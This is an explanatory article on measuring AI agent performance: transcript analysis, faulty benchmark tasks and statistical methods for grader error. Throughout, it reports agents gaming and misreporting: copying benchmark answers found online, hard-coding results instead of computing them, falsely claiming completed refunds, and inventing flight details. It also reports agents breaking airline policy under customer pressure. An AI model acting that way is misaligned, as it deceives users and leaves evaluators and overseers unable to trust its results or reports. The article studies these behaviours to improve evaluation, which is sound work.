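Maintainers can judge the code in a finished patch, but the patch doesn't show whether the agent worked out the repair, found it online or reached it after twenty blind guesses. The transcript usually does, because it records every command the agent ran and everything the computer returned. It can also show where a failed attempt went wrong, and whether a technical fault, such as losing the browser before the page loaded, denied the agent a fair chance.

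### The case for reading transcripts

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass rates can't be trusted without evidence from recorded runs. A pass or a fail can't confirm that an agent has the ability being tested, will be useful at work or will behave safely, though people tend to infer all three from a high score.

Transcripts have exposed scores that were too high or too low. Cybersecurity agents inflated their scores by finding the answers to some challenges in online blogs. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, underrated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of numbers. Researchers at AISI found that some failures in a cybersecurity evaluation were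 refusals, in which the model declined the task or stopped engaging with it. A pass rate does not distinguish refusal from inability, but a safety team should worry much more about refusal, since somebody may find a way to make the model comply.

Kirgis and colleagues tried the approach on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using transcripts from 13 models. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and for signs that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, which suggests a fault in the task. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found 25 faulty tasks. The answer key contradicted the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors, such as a flight whose date in the database differed from the date on the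 customer's reservation.

Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, which were half of the benchmark's 50, so removing them was bound to almost double the score. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had been hiding about half of the agents' capability. The result doesn't establish this, because nobody yet knows how the agents would do on repaired versions of those tasks. The search also began with tasks that agents hardly ever passed, so it was unlikely to find tasks that they passed too easily.

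Careful reviewers of the same tasks don't fully agree on which are faulty. Cuadron and others had earlier listed 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which are among the researchers' 25. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Both models caught nearly all of the 25, but the researchers considered 12 of GPT-5's flags and 9 of Claude's to be mistaken.

The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to an airline whose customers argue a lot, but most of the benchmark's tasks don't test for it.

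How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the question. A single confirmed case of an agent deleting a database is a safety finding, but estimating how often agents cheat requires a method with known rates of misses and false alarms. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore starts with choosing the purpose of the analysis. Its worked example uses transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and checks only whether the evaluation ran as intended.

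### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of this kind. The team ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

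One of the four, AssistantBench, asks agents to answer questions by searching the web. In eight attempts, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Kirgis and colleagues add that some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied from it. The copied answers were correct, so the checkpoint was right to accept them, but they don't show that the agent can research a question. On two science benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues also saw agents write plausible results directly into their programs instead of calculating them.

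Kapoor and colleagues found a worse problem in τ-bench through transcripts. The benchmark's official repository includes a scaffold that shows the model worked examples before it starts, and several of those examples were tasks from the test itself. The scores alone would have looked like good performance. The team had spent about $1,000 on evaluations with that scaffold before discovering the problem, and discarded the results.

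In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. Some obstacles were contradictory instructions. Under AssistantBench's instructions, an agent that can't find the answer should return nothing, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". As a result, agents sometimes submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer, which lowered their scores. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but still declined to answer because the benchmark's instructions were not to guess.

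An obstacle in a failed attempt may not have caused the failure, so we can't conclude that the environment was responsible for 40% of the failures. On two of the benchmarks, almost every attempt, successful or not, included at least one failed tool call. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how often a problem occurs in passes and in failures. If browsers crashed in 40% of failed attempts and 38% of successful ones, crashes would explain very few of the failures.

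Even a large difference wouldn't prove the cause. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed when they recovered from an error, but recovery may be easier on easy tasks. They acknowledge they can't say whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or only to the next error. To find out, researchers have to change the condition and run the agent again, as Shen and colleagues did when they restarted failed attempts from the middle. In a simpler version, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce noticed from the transcripts of a cybersecurity evaluation that some Python packages were missing. They installed the packages, and performance rose by 10%.

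### Disorderly passes

*AgentLens* classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified as lucky. Sahoo and colleagues labelled every action as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping. They merged at least five passing attempts at the same task into a map of successful routes, then scored each new attempt from 0 to 100 by how closely it followed one of those routes and how steadily it moved from exploring to editing to verifying. They classed a pass as lucky if it scored below 47.

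The lucky passes are a mixed group.

| Kind of lucky pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repeated tries with little planning | 42 |
| A partial repair that the tests accepted | 41 |
| A short edit that the agent never tested | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

If the classification is right, the 41 partial repairs are false passes because of a problem in the tests, not in how the agent worked. The 15 unusual but valid solutions are sound. A short untested edit may be careless, or the model may have identified the fault immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of such edits, which helps to explain why 18.7% of its passes count as lucky, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

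The 10.7% also depends on the cutoff score. Sahoo and colleagues took the cutoff from a pilot study, where it best separated passing attempts from failing ones, and then applied it to a somewhat different scoring formula. Their data contain about five attempts per model and task on average, so they could test the label "lucky" by checking whether a model with a disorderly pass is more likely to fail the same task on another attempt. If it isn't, the label describes how the model worked and has little to do with reliability.

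### Passes that broke the rules

In customer service, the agent's instructions often include rules about procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for an attempt that reaches the correct final state but violates a requirement on the way. They had GPT-5 read the transcripts of three models on τ-bench, with four attempts per task, and check whether the agent

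- followed the company's policy in its actions
- described the policy correctly
- reported data accurately
- did what it claimed to have done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions.

An attempt that fails any of these checks no longer counts as a success.

| Model and domain | Pass rate | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
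| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral has a higher pass rate than Kimi on the retail tasks but ranks below it once violations are counted. In the airline domain, between 24% and 35% of each model's violations were actions that the policy forbids. Most of the others were false or inaccurate statements, such as invented flight details or promises that the agent didn't keep.

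The researchers read all 131 flagged airline passes and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as contradictory. This check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. Missed violations could affect the ranking, because GPT-5 judged its own transcripts and had the cleanest record.

A few of the passes were accidents of the simulation. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out. The database stayed unchanged, which happened to be what the checkpoint required.

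*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate. Of 58 perfect-scoring attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation, such as skipping a confirmation or not using a required tool. The more rules a policy contains, the easier it is to break at least one, so rates like these are of little use until somebody sorts the violations by potential harm.

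### False claims of success

Agents can also report completing a task they failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 attempts on τ²-bench by eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed attempts (36%), or about 6% of all attempts, the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, such as processing a refund. The share of failed attempts with such a claim ranged from 13% to 79% across models. Advani classified the messages using a set of word patterns, which agreed with human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

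These attempts are failures, so they don't overlap with corrupt successes, which are passes. These attempts don't affect the pass rate, but they do affect anyone who relies on the agent's own report. This may partly explain why the people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment considered most of the failed conversations successful.

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can operate the phone and check whether the problem is gone, so a false claim is harder to sustain. Advani suspects this explains the difference, though one domain isn't enough to prove it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone apps, false claims made up 75.8% of 1,879 failures by older models such as GPT-4o. That count includes only failures in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure, and excludes more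 than 3,000 attempts that stopped without a report.

Some of these claims may have been true. Advani treats the benchmark's verdict as correct, so if the checkpoint rejected an agent's valid work, the agent's report of success would count as a false claim.

Language models were poor at spotting false claims of success in τ²-bench transcripts. Advani measured how often a model found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. None of the five models tested scored above 65% with any of the instructions tried, even when given the correct task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as proof of completion. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 83% on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

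This result is awkward for one argument for transcript analysis. Kirgis and colleagues answer doubts about language model judges by saying that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. That may well be true, but whether the agent completed the task isn't a very specific question. The judge in Cao and colleagues' study had to compare particular statements with particular records, which probably helps to explain why its flags were more reliable. The two studies also measured different things, and a judge can be right about most of what it flags but still miss a great deal.

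### Four checks on a recorded pass

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* combines several of these ideas into a procedure for deciding whether to believe a recorded result. The researchers applied it to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which scripts grade the agents' work against experts' answers. The procedure keeps the original score and adds four checks.

1. Run the task's own grading code again on the saved output and see whether it gives the same verdict.
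2. Trace where the values in the answer came from. A value may appear in the output of a command the agent ran, in a file it read or in its instructions. If it appears in none of these, the agent may have made it up. GPT-5.5 decides unclear cases by majority over three votes.
3. Compare the agent's final claim with the result of the new grading.
4. Run the agent on the task five more times and see whether all five results fall in the same band: pass, partial credit or fail.

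On a task about pricing options, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four checks: the grader confirmed the result, all 60 values came from calculations or input files, the agent's claim was accurate, and it passed five more times. GPT-5.6 Sol also got full marks on a task about genetic variants, which the grader also confirmed. But the instructions already contained the answer it was supposed to compute, and the transcript showed no computation. It passed three of the five new attempts.

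Five agents had 84 recorded passes on the 50 tasks that the researchers repeated for every agent. Of those passes, 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did. A pass can fail several checks, so the same pass can be counted in more than one row below.

| | Agents' Last Exam, 84 passes | Terminal-Bench, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the new grading | 34 | 24 |
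| Failed the tracing of values | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the comparison with the agent's claim | 7 | 12 |
| Failed the five repeats | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 | 76 |

The 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed at least one of the four checks weren't necessarily all undeserved, partly because a pass that nobody could verify counts as a failed check, just like one where the agent copied the answer. The researchers couldn't rerun the grader for 10 of the 84 passes, and in 9 cases they reached no verdict about where the answer came from. Leaving out the 10 passes with no usable grader raises the share that clears all four checks only to 25.7%, so this rule isn't the main reason the share is low.

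The five repeats have a larger effect, but they measure the agent's reliability rather than whether the recorded work was correct. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing five times in a row, so about two thirds of its passes would fail this check even if every one of them was sound. For an agent that passes 95% of the time, nearly a quarter would fail. On Terminal-Bench, the other three checks together reject at most 55 of the 180 passes, so at least 125 (69%) would have cleared the procedure without the repeats.

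The repeat check can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it only tests whether the repeats agree with one another. Gemini 3.6 Flash had one recorded pass with full marks, then scored zero in all five repeats. Because those five scores agreed, the pass is among the 19 that cleared every check.

Model judges account for less of the drop in passes than the new grading and the repeats, which alone cut the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam to 34. The two checks that rely on a judge remove another 15. Taking three votes from one model reduces random errors but not consistent mistakes. The researchers read all 63 transcripts from two of the agents in which the judge found unearned answers, and agreed with it every time. The check is much weaker at catching an agent that hides an invented value inside a program. When the researchers planted correct answers in clean transcripts, the check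 caught 36 of 38 that had no visible source but only 2 of 45 that a program had written out.

A more basic limit is that the procedure relies on the benchmark's own grader. If the grader accepts incomplete work, it will accept the same work again, and the agent's claim of success will appear true. Agreement between the two gradings therefore shows only that the verdict is repeatable, and establishing whether it is correct requires an audit of the task.

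### When a poor process should count as failure

Whether to fail an agent for how it worked depends first on whether the procedure is part of the job. In customer service it usually is, so the unconfirmed refund described earlier should count as a failure. The attempts in *AgentLens* come from SWE-bench, which grades only whether the final patch passes the tests. If the code is right, an untidy process probably should not count against the agent, except in cost.

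When an agent copies an answer, an evaluator who wants to measure capability should discard the attempt and run the task again with the shortcut blocked. A customer may be glad that the agent found the official repair online, but the pass is no evidence of ability. Counting the attempt as a failure would also be a mistake, because the agent might have succeeded without copying. In Dan and colleagues' test, the model did so on about two thirds of the tasks after they blocked GitHub. The evaluator should also discard and rerun attempts in which an agent deliberately games a check, although the gaming is worth reporting as a safety finding.

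Some actions are unacceptable even if no rule mentions them and the task ends well. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card. A checkpoint that checks only for a booking would pass these runs. One that also checks the card would score them zero, the same score it would give an agent that declined to book. In a real company, using the wrong card causes a dispute with a customer, while declining to book causes a short delay.

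The main objection is that outcomes matter most in the real world, so any success should count. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success which depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a small change. Their answer is convincing for agents that take shortcuts, but less so for agents that are merely clumsy. A team assessing whether a model could break into a corporate network should count a takeover that came after fifty disorganised attempts, since a real attacker wouldn't care how elegant it was, but not one in which the model found the solution to that exercise on a blog.

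Violations also differ in seriousness, but a rule that fails an attempt for any violation treats them all the same. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by the risk they create. Until there are agreed weights, benchmarks can publish both the overall pass rate and the rate of passes with no violation found, which for GPT-5 in retail are 79% and 58%. If they also list the violations, a shop can decide for itself whether misdescribing the refund policy is as bad as breaking it.

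## Study designs that estimate all three parts

Repeated runs, expert reviews and transcripts each provide part of the evidence needed to interpret a pass rate. An evaluator who plans them together can estimate capability, reliability and the checkpoint's error rates from one set of attempts.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. It always passes 50 tasks, passes 20 half the time and never passes 30, so its pass rate is 60%. Experts then review the work and find that it was wrong every time on 10 of the tasks the agent always passed, and right every time on 8 of the tasks it never passed. All the other passes and fails were correct.

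| Tasks | Passes per task | Attempts that passed | Attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 of 10 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 of 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 22 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 600 | 580 |

The true success rate is 58%. The agent can do 68 of the tasks (40 + 20 + 8), and 580 of its 680 attempts at those tasks were correct, so its reliability is 85%. The checkpoint accepted 500 of the 580 correct attempts (86%) and 100 of the 420 incorrect ones (24%).

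The pass rate is only two points too high because the 100 false passes and 80 false fails nearly cancel out. Other estimates based only on the verdicts would also look accurate. The agent passed 70 tasks at least once, close to the 68 it can do, and it passed 86% of its attempts at those 70. But the checkpoint misjudged 18 tasks. If a new version of the agent learned to do the 10 tasks that had false passes, its true success rate would rise to 68% while its pass rate stayed at 60%.

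### Variation between tasks and between attempts

Verdicts vary because the agent finds some tasks harder than others, and because attempts at the same task turn out differently. With qᵢ as the chance of passing task i, the two parts are

variance between tasks = average of qᵢ² − (average of qᵢ)² = 0.55 − 0.36 = 0.19

variance within tasks = average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

The uncertainty of the pass rate depends on whether the evaluator wants the pass rate for these 100 tasks or for all tasks of the same kind. If the tasks are fixed, only the variance within tasks matters, and with m attempts per task the standard error is √(0.05 / 100m). If they are a random sample of possible tasks, it is √(0.19 / 100 + 0.05 / 100m).

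| Standard error of the pass rate | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| For these 100 tasks | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| For all tasks of the same kind | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |

Running ten times as many attempts makes the score on these tasks much more precise but adds little information about other tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers it right to treat the tasks as fixed only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Most people who read a benchmark score want to measure an underlying ability, so they need the larger error estimate, which treats the tasks as a sample.

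Real agents can vary more between runs than the invented one. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, that implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, more than twice the figure in the example.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Suppose a new version of the agent passes the 20 mixed tasks 75% of the time instead of 50% and otherwise behaves the same, so its overall pass rate rises five points to 65%. With ten attempts per task, treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the difference. Subtracting the scores task by task reduces it to 1.4 points, because the difference is zero on every task that both versions always pass or always fail.

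Wang measured this effect on published results from many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the problems or averaging over repeated answers lowered this minimum to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4. After pairing, the remaining variation usually came more from the answers than from the choice of problems, so collecting more answers per problem was worthwhile.

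### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. In the example it is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.05), or 0.79. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* calculates the ICC to accompany recorded scores.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ICC by running models 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA validation questions and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. The table shows some of the results for two OpenAI models with web search. The variance within tasks follows from the other figures.

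| Questions and model | Pass rate | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| GAIA Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.304 |
| GAIA Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.496 |

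Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher ICC as more consistent behaviour, and trust a gain in accuracy only if ICC also rises. But the Level 3 results show that ICC can be higher when behaviour is less consistent. GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, although its results vary more than twice as much between attempts at the same question. GPT-4o failed most of these hard questions almost every time, which left little variance between questions or between attempts. On FRAMES, GPT-5's lower ICC comes mostly from smaller differences between questions and only partly from less steady answers.

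ICC is therefore a poor measure of reliability, meaning how often an agent succeeds at tasks it can do. An agent that passes every task 99% of the time has an ICC of zero, because its pass rate doesn't vary between tasks. ICC also doesn't reveal grading errors. In the 100-task example, it is 0.79 for both the checkpoint's verdicts and the experts' verdicts, although the two disagree on 18 tasks. The variance within tasks can also mislead. In this study a language model judged the answers, so any inconsistency in its verdicts would look like inconsistency in the agent.

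Estimates of ICC from few attempts are often too high. On GAIA Level 3, GPT-4o's estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts per task to 0.304 with 64. The study's formula uses the variance of the observed pass rates as the variance between tasks, but with two attempts those rates differ partly by luck. To correct for this, the variance within tasks can be divided by the number of attempts and subtracted from the variance of the observed pass rates.

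The paper also gives a standard error formula that treats every attempt as independent. For the 100-task example, the formula gives √(0.24 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. This is too large if the tasks are fixed and far too small if they are a sample. The formula would be right for 1,000 different tasks with one attempt each. The confidence intervals in the paper's results are wider and appear to use each question's average instead.

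### Reviewing a random sample of passes and fails

Experts can rarely review 1,000 attempts, so the estimated success rate depends on which ones they choose. If they reviewed only the attempts graded as failures in the example, they would find that 20% were correct and raise the estimate from 60% to 68%. If they reviewed only the attempts graded as passes, they would find that 17% were incorrect and lower it to 50%. They need to review a random sample of both to arrive at the correct rate of 58%.

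*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a review of 150 failed attempts at computer tasks. In 23 of them (15.3%), the checker had rejected correct work or the task was broken. On 104 attempts that two groups of people and two language models all reviewed, the share judged to be wrong fails ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.

Shahidi and colleagues checked both pass and fail verdicts on Meta's automatically built benchmarks. They drew 30 tasks at random from about 600 and had a strong and a weak model attempt each one. Engineers rated 40 of the 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails, on tasks whose descriptions omitted details that the grader expected. Because the engineers also reviewed passes, this is better evidence that false fails were the main problem than a review of fails alone. However, only one engineer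 rated each task, and the engineers saw the grader's reasoning, which may have influenced them.

Prediction-powered inference combines a sample like this with the automatic verdicts on all attempts. Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced it in *Science* in 2023, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to evaluations that use language models as judges. In its simplest form, the estimate is

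success rate = average automatic verdict on all attempts + average of (expert verdict − automatic verdict) on the reviewed attempts

Suppose experts review 200 of the 1,000 attempts in the example and the sample matches the whole. The sample contains 20 false passes and 16 false fails, so the average correction is (16 − 20) / 200, or −2 points, and the estimate is 58%. Its standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 if the evaluator averaged the experts' verdicts alone.

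The improvement is small because the checkpoint is wrong 18% of the time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many reviews such a design can save. Suppose a study without automatic verdicts would need n* expert reviews, and let R² be the squared correlation between automatic and expert verdicts. However many attempts the automatic grader judges, the study still needs at least

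n* × (1 − R²)

reviews. In the example R² is 0.40, so automatic verdicts can save at most 40% of the reviews. Kim describes a more favourable case with an R² of 0.7, in which experts would otherwise have to review 200 items. With 2,000 automatic ratings, 65 reviews are enough. These savings assume independent items, and ten attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

Evaluators can also review some attempts more often than others, provided they know each attempt's chance of selection. They first predict whether each attempt was correct, for example from its automatic verdict. For a reviewed attempt, they then add

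(expert verdict − prediction) / chance of being reviewed

and they average the results over all attempts. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of review has its error counted ten times, to represent the nine similar ones that nobody reviewed. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Kim calculates that concentrating reviews where the automatic grader is least informative can save up to about 13% of them, but only when its quality differs greatly between types of item.

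This design avoids the weakness of the Rogan-Gladen formula, which fails when a judge's error rates differ between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges accepted 84% to 88% of correct work in the shortest third of transcripts but 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent whose correct work produces longer transcripts would receive an unfairly low score, even from a judge that doesn't know which agent it is grading.

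Ameur and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with four agents. Correcting every agent with the same error rates gave estimates up to 24.5 points off and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When experts reviewed a random sample of each agent's work, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. In a separate simulation, they estimated the judge's error rates for 48 types of transcript. Even with 4,800 expert labels, the typical error for a new agent was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when experts reviewed a random 12% of its attempts. These results come from partly artificial data in which the expert labels are always right, so real reviews would do somewhat worse.

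An evaluator who stops reviewing as soon as the result looks decisive also needs confidence intervals designed for continuous checking. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every attempt, every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations. The intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider on average.

### Several imperfect graders

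Some methods try to estimate the error rates of imperfect graders from the pattern of agreement among them, without any expert verdicts. Statisticians call these latent-class models because the true class of each attempt, correct or incorrect, is hidden.

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that applying two imperfect diagnostic tests to two populations with different rates of disease can be enough to estimate both the disease rates and the tests' error rates. For agents, the tests could be a test suite and a language model judge, and the populations could be the attempts of a strong agent and a weak one. Each agent's attempts fall into four groups: accepted by both graders, rejected by both, accepted only by the test suite, or accepted only by the judge. The four shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers per agent and six in total. There are also six unknowns: the two agents'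 success rates, and each grader's rates of accepting correct work and incorrect work.

The calculation requires each grader to have the same error rates for both agents, which Ameur and colleagues' results suggest is often false. With three graders, one agent is enough, because there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Either way, the graders' errors must be independent once we know whether the work was correct. The covariance of two graders' verdicts, a measure of how much they vary together, is then

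p(1 − p) × (s₁ − f₁) × (s₂ − f₂)

where p is the success rate and each grader has its own s and f, as in the earlier equation for the pass rate. Under this assumption, two graders agree beyond chance only because both respond to the truth, so strong agreement implies accurate graders.

This inference fails when judges make the same errors. Suppose three judges in the 100-task example all relied on the same faulty official solutions. They would all accept the wrong work on 10 tasks and reject the correct work on 8, so they would agree on every attempt. The model would then estimate perfect accuracy for all three judges and a 60% success rate for the agent.

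Language models do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of two judges averaged 0.39. A panel of k equally correlated judges is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39)

independent votes. That is 2.2 votes for nine judges, and the figure can never exceed 2.6 however many similar judges join the panel.

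Taking the majority vote of repeated calls to one judge can also increase the share of wrong answers accepted. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the smallest model accepted 79% of incorrect answers and slightly more of the correct ones. A majority of nine independent votes from such a model would accept a wrong answer about 97% of the time.

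*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that graders make independent errors, since models share training data and methods. Without that assumption, agreement among graders gives only a range of possible success rates, and narrowing the range requires outside evidence about their accuracy. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the true success rate was 52.5%. Assuming independence gave 50.2%, and allowing for the actual amount of dependence gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%. A real evaluator would need expert reviews to know how much dependence to allow for, and a random sample of those reviews could be used to estimate the success rate without the graders.

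### Abilities and difficulties on one scale

Item response models, which come from educational testing, use results from many agents to estimate the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each agent. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, an agent of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. Results from a single agent, as in the 100-task example, can't show whether low scores reflect a weak agent or hard tasks.

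*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, fits this model to 250 tasks with four attempts per agent. Because every agent attempted every task the same number of times, ranking agents by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass@1. The model also puts agents and tasks on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) are above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent should pass each of them less than half the time.

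The benefit is greater when agents have attempted different tasks. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined results from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a benchmark of software optimisation. Few agents appear on more than one of these leaderboards, but many models and scaffolds do, so they modelled an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. This predicted results for new combinations of model and scaffold significantly better than using each task's average pass rate. They could also predict results on a new benchmark by estimating each task's difficulty from its description, solution and tests. However, their main analysis reduced repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench to a single majority verdict, which discards the evidence about reliability.

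Hierarchical models keep that evidence by grouping tasks. If an agent has attempted a task only twice, the model moves the task's estimated pass rate towards the rates of similar tasks, and moves it less as attempts accumulate. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied such a model, with tasks grouped by benchmark, to tests of data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. It estimated the effects of temperature, tool access, prompts and the number of tokens together. Adding a level that grouped the benchmarks by domain made the fit slightly worse.

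The largest application to agents is by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks, most of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They asked how well a ranking would survive a change of tasks or scaffold. For the nine benchmarks on that leaderboard, they calculated a coefficient from 0 to 1. When the aim is to rank models within one benchmark, it is

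M / (M + MT / tasks + MS / scaffolds + E / (tasks × scaffolds))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, MT and MS are the variances from models suiting particular tasks and particular scaffolds, respectively, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by the number of tasks.

Rankings of complete agents were very stable, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.99, but the coefficients for rankings of the underlying models ranged from only 0.15 to 0.84. The leaderboard is therefore much better evidence that one agent beats another than that one model beats another. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the model coefficient by at most 0.10 on any benchmark, and only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. Most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates are rough. The Online-Mind2Web coefficient of 0.15,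 which reflects how similarly two scaffolds would rank the models, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.58.

These coefficients measure how stable the rankings are, not how often an agent repeats a success. The data included too few repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task to separate chance from differences in which tasks suited which agent.

### Broken tasks look like hard tasks

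All these models are fitted to the checkpoint's verdicts. In the 100-task example, the agent has no passes in ten attempts on each of the 22 tasks it couldn't do and each of the 8 where its correct work was rejected. If other agents fail these tasks too, an item response model will place all 30 at the top of the difficulty scale. It will also place the 10 tasks with false passes among the easiest. Some versions of the model allow for a limit on how often even a very able agent can pass a task. But when no agent passes, a low limit and a high difficulty fit the results equally well.

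The models can help find flawed tasks when some agents pass. If a task measures the same ability as the rest of the benchmark, stronger agents should pass it more often. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions whose results don't rise with the overall score, or that correlate negatively with other questions. On nine benchmarks, expert review found flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. These benchmarks were mostly ordinary question-and-answer tests, where thousands of questions make a full review impractical.

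Leaving invalid questions in a benchmark can greatly change a model's rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third last to second place on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after earlier researchers removed the invalid questions, about 5% of the total.

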